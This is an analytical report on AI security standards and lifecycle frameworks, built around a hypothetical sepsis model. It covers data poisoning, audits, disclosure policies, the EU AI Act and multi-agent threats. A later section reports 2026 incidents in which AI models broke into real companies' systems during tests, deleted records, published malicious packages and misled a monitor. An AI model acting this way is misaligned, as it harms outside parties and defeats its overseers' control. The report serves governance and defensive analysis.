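Some practitioners doubt that using an ordinary security standard instead would be enough. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK who worked at companies that use AI in their core business. Eleven reported a lack of AI-specific standards for trustworthy AI, and eight reported a lack of tools for assessing AI systems.

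Fewer participants commented on security standards. Two worried that assessments such as ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, were insufficient for AI. One participant objected that the standard captures a system at a single point in time and does not address threats specific to AI. The objection about timing applies better to the certificate than to the standard, which requires continuous monitoring and improvement. Three other participants found existing security measures sufficient for at least some aspects of their AI systems.

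Participants' jobs seem to have influenced their answers. Six of the 15 worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity. These six included the two participants who doubted ISO/IEC 27001 and all three who raised data poisoning or adversarial attacks, but only one of the three who were satisfied with existing measures. This would make sense if people who deal with attacks know more about them. But the numbers are tiny, and the researchers found participants through their own professional networks. The complaint about ISO/IEC 27001 also isn't direct evidence about the three frameworks in the audit.

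The interviews give further reasons to be cautious about certificates. Companies pay their auditors, some auditors discuss problems with the company before writing the official report, and employees' bonuses can depend on passing the audit. Ten of the 15 participants said they had to take other companies' compliance on trust. A hospital could visit the sepsis model's developer, inspect its certificates and still not know whether anyone had tampered with the training records.

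### The lack of agreed tests

More precise standards would help less if nobody could check whether organisations followed them. Gekker and colleagues argue that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance, despite the growing number of AI security standards, and they consider this a major gap. Their research agenda draws on the views of more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society, who ranked assessment and auditing protocols seventh in importance among its priorities.

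Part of the difficulty is technical. Gekker and colleagues point out that data poisoning does not fit existing audit procedures, that reliable tools do not yet exist for many attacks on AI, and that the field has no consensus on what to test. An auditor can check that the hospital encrypts its training records and limits who can edit them, but it is much harder to show that none of the records is poisoned.

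Many organisations have no process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37 per cent of organisations had one.

Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments of AI, and they disclose that the agenda's recommendations could expand the company's market. Independent reviewers checked the paper for this kind of bias. The practitioners' complaint about missing assessment tools also supports the agenda's account of the problem, but it doesn't show that services like Irregular's are the best solution.

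Gekker and colleagues also want researchers to test whether assessments find real vulnerabilities, give consistent results when different people carry them out, and give better scores to organisations that go on to have fewer incidents. The audit by Madhavan and colleagues provides some evidence of consistency, but none that organisations using a better-scoring framework suffer fewer attacks.

Numerical scores may never be enough to assess AI security. A report quoted in *On AI Security*, a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, argues that benchmarks do not work for measuring AI capabilities, let alone security. It recounts how software security moved over 30 years from testing finished programs from the outside, to analysing their code and design, to setting standards for how organisations build software. If AI security follows the same course, NIST is right to concentrate on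 processes, but it would still need to describe them precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether anyone had followed them.

Security teams record the flaws they find in shared catalogues such as CVE, which lists individual vulnerabilities, and CWE, which lists types of weakness. According to *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024), these catalogues suit static errors in code but lack support for flaws that come from data. A hospital can look up known flaws in its database software, but may find no entry for a backdoor that a model learned from poisoned records.

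### Will developers accept reports of attacks?

Outside researchers can find weaknesses without a formal audit, but they need a way to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the vulnerability-disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36 per cent had no public reporting channel and only 18 per cent mentioned AI issues. Companies that provide AI models did best, with about half mentioning AI issues and only 8 per cent lacking a channel. Among vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68 per cent had no channel.

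The table shows how often the policies explicitly included or excluded five kinds of attack.

| Attack | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

At most seven of the 264 vendors therefore had a public policy that named data poisoning, and at most five had one that named adversarial examples. Other vendors may still accept reports of these attacks. A policy that covers any unauthorised access to data could include an attack it does not name, and ten vendors ran private programmes with no public scope. But someone who found poisoned records in the sepsis model's training data would often have to guess whether the developer wanted to hear about them.

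Vendors sometimes had practical reasons for excluding an attack from their reward programmes. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. If it rewarded jailbreak reports, it could end up paying repeatedly for reports of a problem it already knew about and might not be able to fix fully.

Company policies on AI have been changing quickly. Piao and colleagues counted seven companies that updated theirs in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. The data end in August 2025, so coverage may have improved since.

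The auditors had criticised NIST for lacking explicit channels for third-party reports. Many vendors lack such channels, which is consistent with that criticism, but the disclosure study did not examine which vendors followed NIST's framework, so it cannot show that clearer guidance would have led them to set up a channel.

### Missing content, detail and verification

NIST's framework and ALTAI omit little about older attacks such as data poisoning. Prompt injection is a clearer omission. NIST's 2023 framework does not include it among its examples, and ALTAI dates from 2020, before the attack became common.

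Missing detail is a more widespread problem, and the audit is most useful as evidence of it. ALTAI's question on data poisoning is as open-ended as its question on red-teaming. Gekker and colleagues recommend requirements that an assessor can measure, such as how quickly a monitoring system must detect a problem and how many false alarms it may raise. For the sepsis model, the hospital might require two named people to approve any bulk change to the labels, and an automatic alert within an hour if someone makes a change without their approval.

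A framework can call for backdoor testing, but no existing test can reliably rule out backdoors, and rewording the framework would not change that. For now, the hospital can ask for evidence on narrower questions: who could edit the training records, whether the files still match their registered hashes, what problems an independent team found when it attacked the model, and whether the developer fixed them.

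## Do lifecycle guides written for security close the gap?

Since 2023, security agencies and standards bodies have published guides to protecting AI systems. These guides describe attacks in much more detail than the trustworthy-AI frameworks do, and several organise the defences by lifecycle stage. But most are voluntary, and they rarely explain how an outsider could check that a developer has followed them.

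### The guides and their status in late 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023, and agencies from more than a dozen other countries endorsed them. The guidelines cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

The UK government expanded on this advice in January 2025 with a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The code has 13 principles and adds an end-of-life stage, when an organisation disposes of its models and data. ETSI, the standards body behind the data-quality metrics described earlier, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements bind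 only organisations that adopt the standard or accept it in a contract.

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It covers only data, but in more depth than the other guides.

NIST has two projects under way. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) adapt the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. Their preliminary draft has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first deals directly with attacks on a system like the sepsis model. The draft's tables follow the framework's six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), so a developer has to work out which advice belongs to which lifecycle stage.

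NIST planned to release a fuller draft of the Cyber AI Profile in 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, was still reporting feedback for that draft. Participants had asked for consistent terms, practical examples and a profile that stays stable over time.

NIST's other project is a set of "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five, including one for predictive models, the type used for sepsis, and one for AI developers. NIST aimed to release the first public draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. On 20 October 2026, after that year had ended, the project's page listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive-AI overlay.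 Organisations can choose how many of the suggestions to use, if any.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to describe threats to AI systems throughout their lifecycle, and ways to detect and reduce them. It was at the preparatory stage when *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) surveyed the field for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. National standards bodies had a full draft to vote on by 2025. Because the document offers guidance instead of requirements, auditors will not be able to use it as a basis for certification.

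Voluntary guidance can have legal effect. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

### The legal duty in Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only binding rule in this group. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, Article 15 does not apply yet.

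Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify which measures are enough. A European standard, known in draft as prEN 18282, is meant to specify them. Developers who follow it will be presumed to comply only once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Following ETSI's EN 304 223 does not bring that presumption, because the Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the Act. A developer could meet every mandatory requirement in EN 304 223 and still have to show separately that it complies with Article 15.

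### Poisoned training data, stage by stage

At the design stage, the 2023 guidelines recommend a threat model, and the UK code lists data poisoning among the attacks that a threat model should cover. The sepsis developer would write down everyone who can add or change a training record, such as ward staff, the contractor who cleans the data and the clinicians who label it. For each person, the team would consider what harmful change they could make and who would notice. This is more concrete than ALTAI's question about whether the team has considered poisoning.

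At the data stage, the UK code and EN 304 223 call for records of where public training data came from. The code's reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. For web pages, the record should include each page's address and the time of collection. Suppose an attacker controlled a medical website from 3 to 9 March. A developer that copied the site on 1 March could rule out that attack only if it had recorded the date.

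*AI Data Security* adds digital signatures. Unlike a hash, a signature shows who approved a file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The guide recommends signing the original dataset and having anyone who revises it sign the new version. If someone relabels 200 sepsis patients as healthy, the developer can trace the change to an account and a date. The guide also recommends filtering out anomalous records before training.

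Access limits make such changes harder. Under the UK code, developers should keep training environments separate from other systems and give staff no more access than they need. The contractor who cleans blood results, for example, should not be able to edit the sepsis labels.

The code and EN 304 223 require security testing before release, and the 2023 guidelines recommend red-teaming at the same stage. None of them sets a backdoor test that a model must pass. The guides also call for hashes of the finished model's files.

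Once the model is in use, the UK code calls for analysing its logs for signs of poisoning and recommends treating a major update as a new model that needs its own security tests. It also calls for the ability to restore a "known good state", which may not be the most recent backup. If the company released versions in February, May and August, and someone altered the labels in March, going back from August to May would restore a poisoned model. The company needs the signed history of the data to know that only the February version is safe.

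The table sets out which of these measures the law requires and what an outsider can check.

| Measure | Where it is advised | Duty for high-risk systems under the AI Act | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 2023 guidelines; UK code; EN 304 223 | Yes, in substance: the provider must identify foreseeable risks | That a dated document covers poisoning and names who can change the data |
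| Source records | UK code; EN 304 223; *AI Data Security* | Yes: Article 10 covers the origin of data | Whether a sample of records matches its stated sources |
| Signed datasets | *AI Data Security* | Not by name | Whether anyone changed the data after signing |
| Access limits | All four guides | Not by name, but security must suit the risk | Permissions and the log of edits |
| Security tests | 2023 guidelines; UK code; EN 304 223 | Measures to detect poisoning, where appropriate | Who ran which tests, and the results |
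| Rollback | 2023 guidelines; UK code; EN 304 223 | Corrective action, though not by this method | Whether staff can restore an earlier version in an exercise |

The checks in the last column vary in strength. Hashes and signatures cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing. An auditor could look for such tampering by comparing training records with the original patient charts. If 250 of 100,000 records had been altered, a random sample of 300 would have only a 53 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditor would also have to recognise the alteration, which is impossible if the attacker changed the chart as well.

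### Turning guidance into executable rules

Two assessors can read the same security guidance and reach different verdicts on the same project. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) try to reduce this problem in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* by turning guidance into rules that a program can run. They start from MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS also lists mitigations for many techniques, but it provides no method for judging whether an organisation has implemented them well enough.

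In the method designed by Huang and colleagues, an assessor inspects evidence such as configuration files, build logs and security reports, and scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The full list has 62 controls. Each mitigation in ATLAS depends on mandatory controls, which must all be in place, and on compensating controls, which can substitute for one another. The program then calculates:

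mitigation strength = the lower of (weakest mandatory control, strongest compensating control)

In an invented example, the sepsis developer wants to stop people tampering with training data. Access limits and edit logs are mandatory, and the developer scores 1 and 2 on them. Two-person approval (3) and weekly manual checks (0) can substitute for each other, so only the higher score counts. The overall strength is the lower of the weakest mandatory score (1) and the best substitute score (3), which is 1. Better manual checks would not change this, but raising access limits to 3 would raise the strength to 2, because edit logs would then be the lowest score.

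Each attack technique then receives a feasibility rating from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. A technique is rated 3 if any of its core mitigations is missing. It is rated 0 only if every core mitigation has full strength and the optional ones score at least 2.

The team used an automated solver to check the program's logic for inconsistencies, such as a stronger control making an attack appear easier. It found none in 302 checks, which establishes that the rules are consistent with one another. The researchers did not attack any real systems, and the solver cannot establish that a technique rated 0 would fail against one.

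They tested the method on five open-source projects. KServe, vLLM and TorchServe run models, Ultralytics is a computer-vision toolkit, and the smallest project is an example application that classifies cassava leaves. Public files contained evidence for only 15 of the 62 controls. The researchers rated 54 attack techniques, then recalculated the ratings as if each project had fully implemented up to eight of those controls, such as vulnerability scanning and hashes for released models.

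| Project | Techniques rated 3 (easiest), before → after | Techniques rated 0 (hardest), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| KServe | 19 → 19 | 2 → 9 |
| vLLM | 25 → 25 | 0 → 9 |
| Ultralytics | 42 → 38 | 0 → 9 |
| TorchServe | 30 → 25 | 0 → 9 |
| Cassava example | 54 → 43 | 0 → 9 |

Every project improved, but each still had at least 19 attack techniques with the worst rating, because controls essential for stopping them were missing from the evidence. The method scores any control that isn't publicly documented as absent, so a bad rating may reflect poor documentation rather than poor security.

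The researchers also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM. They added automatic code scanning and a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. In each project, one technique out of 54 moved down by one level.

The trial is weak evidence about data poisoning. The full framework has one control for auditing a language model's training text and another for backdoor testing, but the 15 controls that the researchers scored included neither. A project also gets the top score on the backdoor control for running a test automatically before each release, even if the test misses most backdoors.

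Human judgement affects the results. When two assessors scored the 15 controls for KServe and vLLM, they gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level in 29. They disagreed about release hashes for both projects, even though checking for a hash seems simple. Which controls are mandatory matters even more. When all controls were mandatory, every technique received the worst rating in all five projects, and the simulated improvements made no difference.

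Other attempts start from NIST's work. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), combines NIST's security standards with ATLAS to help organisations select and assess controls. Sudarsan and colleagues (2025) turn NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into controls with evidence attached. Starting from that framework has the advantage of covering fairness and privacy as well as security, but its 2023 text omits attacks such as prompt injection. Anyone who takes this approach has to add those attacks, or the evidence will not cover them.

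### What better guidance cannot fix

A developer can follow good advice and still be exposed because the available defence is weak. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* gives the example of a method that compares training records with a small trusted set and removes the outliers. It works efficiently on large datasets but does not stop label flipping, one of the simplest forms of poisoning. If the contractor marks real sepsis cases as healthy, only the labels are wrong, and the pulse and blood readings are still typical of sepsis patients.

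Security teams also lack a good way to decide which AI flaws to fix first. For ordinary software, they often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much that would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. The same paper argues that these scores don't properly account for a model making worse decisions, and that a fixed score can become outdated as a model learns from new data. A backdoor that makes a model miss sepsis in a few patients might get a modest score because the system stays online and leaks no data.

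Audits have a similar weakness. Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023 that no standards covered the skills and tools of the people who would assess AI systems under the EU's planned law. They also found that existing standards seemed to lack measures of robustness and methods for tracing data, and they warned that some of the underlying research might not be mature enough to standardise. Gekker and colleagues still describe the lack of audit methods as a major gap in their 2026 research agenda, so new guides have done little to close it.

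The security guides therefore supply the missing content and much of the missing detail, but they solve only part of the verification problem. They are based mainly on expert judgement, and it is still unclear whether organisations that follow them suffer fewer successful attacks.

### One framework or two?

Separate documents for ethics and security can leave gaps where their subjects overlap. Suppose the sepsis developer's security team follows its guide's advice to filter out anomalous training records, and removes the most unusual 1,000 of 100,000. These might include 200 of the 2,000 records from a small patient group, because its members' readings differ from the majority's. That group loses 10 per cent of its data, while everyone else loses 0.8 per cent. The fairness team may never learn why the model became worse for that group.

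Bezombes and colleagues identified a risk in treating cybersecurity and trustworthiness separately in European standards, where one joint committee of CEN and CENELEC handles cybersecurity and another handles AI, including trustworthiness. They argued that the two subjects support each other. Human oversight can reveal an attack as well as an ordinary fault, and tracing data helps maintain its quality and address poisoning. They singled out conformity assessment as an area where the separation could cause problems.

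Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, go further and propose one taxonomy for both security and safety. It contains 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 25 categories of harmful content and safety problems. They point out that an attacker might use prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data at the same time, so teams that handle content and security separately could each see only half of the attack.

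The comparison of frameworks is less persuasive because it gives Cisco's own framework full marks on all seven dimensions and no rival full marks on more than one, and Cisco sells AI security products. The safety half of the framework also concentrates on harmful content, so it would be little help with a sepsis model that misses more cases among women.

There are good reasons to keep security separate. Huang and colleagues argue that accidental failures and deliberate attacks need different methods of assessment. If a joint framework combined the two into one score, excellent documentation could offset a missing defence. Openness can also weaken security. Patients benefit from knowing how well a model works for people like them, but publishing the exact rules of a poisoning filter helps attackers avoid it.

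The guides also need updating at different rates. The basic principles have changed little since 2019, but attack catalogues need frequent revision, so a joint document would have to be reissued for every new attack or fall behind. Length is another problem. The tables in NIST's preliminary Cyber AI Profile already fill about 70 pages, and Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether presenting its three focus areas separately would be more useful.

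The case for two guides is stronger, provided that an organisation uses both together when it decides whether to release a model. The hospital and the developer could keep one register of controls that affect both security and other principles, with a named owner for each control. The anomaly filter's owner would have to report how many suspicious records the filter removed and how many patients each group lost, then retest recall in every group. The release reviewer would see these results together and could reject a filter that protected the model from poisoning by removing the records of patients the model already served worst.

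## Do the stages still fit general-purpose models and AI agents?

In the example so far, one developer trained the sepsis model, tested it and handed over a finished version. But a company could build a sepsis tool on another firm's general-purpose model and let it act as an agent that orders blood tests or messages doctors. That would cast doubt on three assumptions behind lifecycle frameworks: that one organisation controls every stage up to release, that the system is finished by then, and that harm begins only once people use it.

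### Who controls each stage

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability in applications of large language models. It divides the parties into providers, who supply the model; integrators, who add prompts, document search and tools; deployers, who put the product to use; and overseers. It reports that organisations routinely deploy these applications without naming who is accountable, recording how an output was produced or giving people a way to get it corrected.

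Providers also depend on whoever supplied their training data. A hospital that buys the new sepsis tool therefore relies on three outside parties, and it can check less at each step back along the supply chain.

| Party | What it controls | What the hospital can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | The text the model learned from | A published summary of the training content | Whether any of the text was poisoned |
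| Model developer | The model's weights, safety training and updates | Published test results, and answers to the hospital's own questions | How the developer trained the model, and what each update changed |
| Sepsis company | Prompts, fine-tuning, document search and alert threshold | Recall in each patient group, using the hospital's past records | Whether the company retested the tool after each update to the model |

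The AI Act helps the sepsis company more than the hospital. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for authorities or for companies that build on the model. The hospital has to get that information through its contract with the sepsis company, which can pass on only what the model developer disclosed.

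Many developers keep the weights and sell access to the model over the internet. The hospital then cannot hash the weights or search them for backdoors, but it can ask the same question several times. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, ten answers to a clinical question fall into groups of seven, two and one according to their meaning. The spread is:

entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

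The maximum entropy for three groups is 1.10, so the answers vary a lot, which suggests that the model has no firm basis for any of them. But if the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy would be zero. To catch a consistent error, the hospital needs to compare the answers with a source that covers the question, such as treatment guidelines.

### When is the system finished?

A tool built on a general-purpose model can change even when the patients and their data do not. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers alter weights, safety measures and standing instructions after release, while deployers alter prompts and document collections. The system running a week after a regulator's inspection may therefore differ from the one inspected.

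Frequent updates leave too little time to measure each version on live patients. If the hospital sees 90 sepsis cases a month and the model developer issues an update every three months, each version will be used on about 270 cases. A patient group that makes up a tenth of them would have only 27, too few to check a five-point limit on gaps in recall. The hospital could instead test each new version on a fixed set of past records before switching to it. That is much faster, but the records get older, and the hospital can't use them to learn how nurses respond to the alerts.

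An agent with memory can change its behaviour without any change to its model. It saves notes from earlier tasks and reads them later, so two copies that passed the same test could behave differently after a month on different wards. An attacker who gets a false note into the memory could affect patients who arrive weeks later.

Adding tools can also undo earlier protections. The hospital limited the damage from prompt injection by giving its letter-reading assistant no way to send messages. If an administrator connects the assistant to email six months later, a malicious letter could then cause it to send out patients' records. The model's hash and test results would still be the same as on the day of approval.

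### Harm during testing

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during safety tests. The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. It covers four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that limit hacking by released versions.

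| Claude model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |
| Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
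| Internal research model | It broke into outside accounts, but stopped once it concluded that they were real |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious, partly because it had never tested models in an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution.

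Meta and Google had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the security-testing company whose staff helped write Gekker and colleagues' research agenda. Irregular described this as the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran.

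According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the behaviour was not misalignment and that its model stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Google's short statement does not settle the matter, because Anthropic first took a similar view of its own incidents and changed its mind only after weeks of analysis.

A case at OpenAI had a different cause. Its agent found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

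These incidents are a problem for any framework whose main check comes just before release, because the harm had already happened by then. They also affected parties that no list of users or patients would include, such as a company that happened to share its name with an invented one. Responsibility was split even during testing. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

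The original sepsis model only produces a score, so testing it on old records can hardly harm anyone outside the test. An agent that orders drugs could place real orders during a test, so the hospital should first confirm that the test system has no connection to the real pharmacy.

For this stage, the voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include testing the monitors themselves and verifying containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that these practices apply especially to models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) goes further, calling for federal testing standards with requirements for containment and disclosure.

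### Does the EU AI Act cover testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials, and it is unclear whether an accidental connection to the internet would count.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not apply to testing and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat a model's escape as putting it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) contrasts his view with that of an unnamed Commission official. The official accepts that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing itself, but maintains that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging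 Face, which has customers in the EU.

The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must manage an advanced model's serious risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that the Act is a product law built around events such as placing a model on the market, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions.

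The lawyers' reading fits the exemption's wording better, but it could let a company use a powerful model internally for years without ever becoming subject to the duties to manage its risks. The Commission's reading avoids this. Under the official's version of it, though, the duties would become enforceable only after an outsider had been harmed, and a rule on containment would be more useful if it applied before the test.

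The inquiries are still at an early stage. The AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Among other things, it asked whether their models run in environments that they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October the Commission also held a special meeting of its scientific panel on incidents in which developers lost control of models. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

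### How well security frameworks cover groups of agents

At the hospital, one agent might read referral letters, a second update patient records and a third book tests. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scores 16 security and governance frameworks on how well they cover threats to groups of agents like this. The researchers had a generative AI model read a long technical description of multi-agent systems and propose threats that would not arise with a single model. A specialist in AI agents reviewed the model's list of about 1,700 candidates, and the final list has 193 threats in nine categories.

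The researchers scored each framework on each threat using a three-point scale, and considered an average of 2 the minimum to expect. Two categories had the lowest averages across the 16 frameworks:

- **Non-determinism (1.231).** An agent may act differently each time it receives the same input, so passing a test once proves little. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 200, ten test runs will miss it 95 per cent of the time.
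- **Data leakage (1.340).** Agents that share memory and tools can pass on information that the recipient should not have.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest overall, at 65.3 per cent, and also on design. A toolkit from the US Defense Department scored highest on development and operation. Five of the threats had no coverage in any framework.

Some of the threats concern human oversight. An approval screen might describe an action only as "Schedule follow-up emails" when the action uses five tools, one of which searches 50,000 customer records. With several agents, there may be no screen that shows the whole sequence, so a nurse could approve every step without seeing the steps' combined effect.

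The scores are less reliable than these examples. Nguyen and colleagues state that no framework covered a majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 65.3 per cent. The percentage may be an average score of 1.96 divided by the maximum of 3. If the scale starts at 1, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33 per cent.

The choice of threats also affects the result. The researchers told the AI model to avoid risks that NIST's publications already described, so those publications were likely to score badly. They also had not finished checking the evidence for each threat, so the list mixes attacks that have happened with ones that may never work.

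### What NIST has produced on agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source agent protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST then invited organisations in finance, health care and education to listening sessions, and its cybersecurity centre released a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation.

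Two posts on NIST's website continue the work on identity. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argues for giving agents a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, discusses how to design one. Identity matters for accountability. If the agent that orders tests logs in with a nurse's account, the hospital cannot tell from its records which of them placed an order, and it cannot block the agent without also blocking the nurse.

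NIST released the incident practices with NSA and CISA in October and the draft taxonomy of attacks on agents in November. It intends the taxonomy as a common vocabulary for later standards and guides. None of these documents is a finished standard that a hospital could require its supplier to meet.

### Add stages, or replace them?

One response is to keep the lifecycle and add stages and duties for agents. The 2026 incidents are the best argument for it. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A check before testing could have required someone to confirm the isolation, list the systems the model was allowed to attack and name the person who could stop the test. Such a check takes little effort, and an outsider can verify it. Lawmakers also need identifiable events to attach duties to, as the dispute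 over the AI Act shows.

But each new stage addresses an unexpected problem that has already occurred. Reviewers at a gate also approve a system as it is at the time, and agents can change afterward.

The alternative is continuous assurance, which replaces one-off approval with evidence that the developer and outside reviewers keep up to date for as long as the system exists. Its supporters can point to Anthropic's fourth incident, which happened in January. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. It went unnoticed until August, when staff found the relevant transcripts because they were preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

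What outside reviewers can find depends heavily on their access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a newer arrangement that gives METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, so they can look for problems that the company has not thought to write down.

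However, continuous assurance depends heavily on software. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, and its first filter flagged 9.2 million of them. Reading those at one minute each would take a person about 85 working years, so Anthropic used Claude to review them. But automated reviewers can be misled. When Anthropic tried out a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated and raise no alarm. Monitoring also tends to find harm after it has begun, which is too late to prevent a deleted record or a wrong dose.

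Replacing stages altogether would therefore remove the only control that works before an irreversible action. It would be better to keep the gates but require approval when what a system can do changes, and to rely on continuously collected evidence between approvals. The hospital could require a new approval before anyone tests an agent near live systems, replaces the underlying model, or adds a tool that can send messages or change records. When a guideline in the document store is revised, the hospital would only need to rerun the fixed tests automatically.

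The hospital can enforce those rules on its own staff and, through a contract, on the sepsis company. But it is unlikely to get employee-level access to the firm that trained the general-purpose model. Regulators would have to require the firm to give independent reviewers that access, or large customers would have to demand it together.
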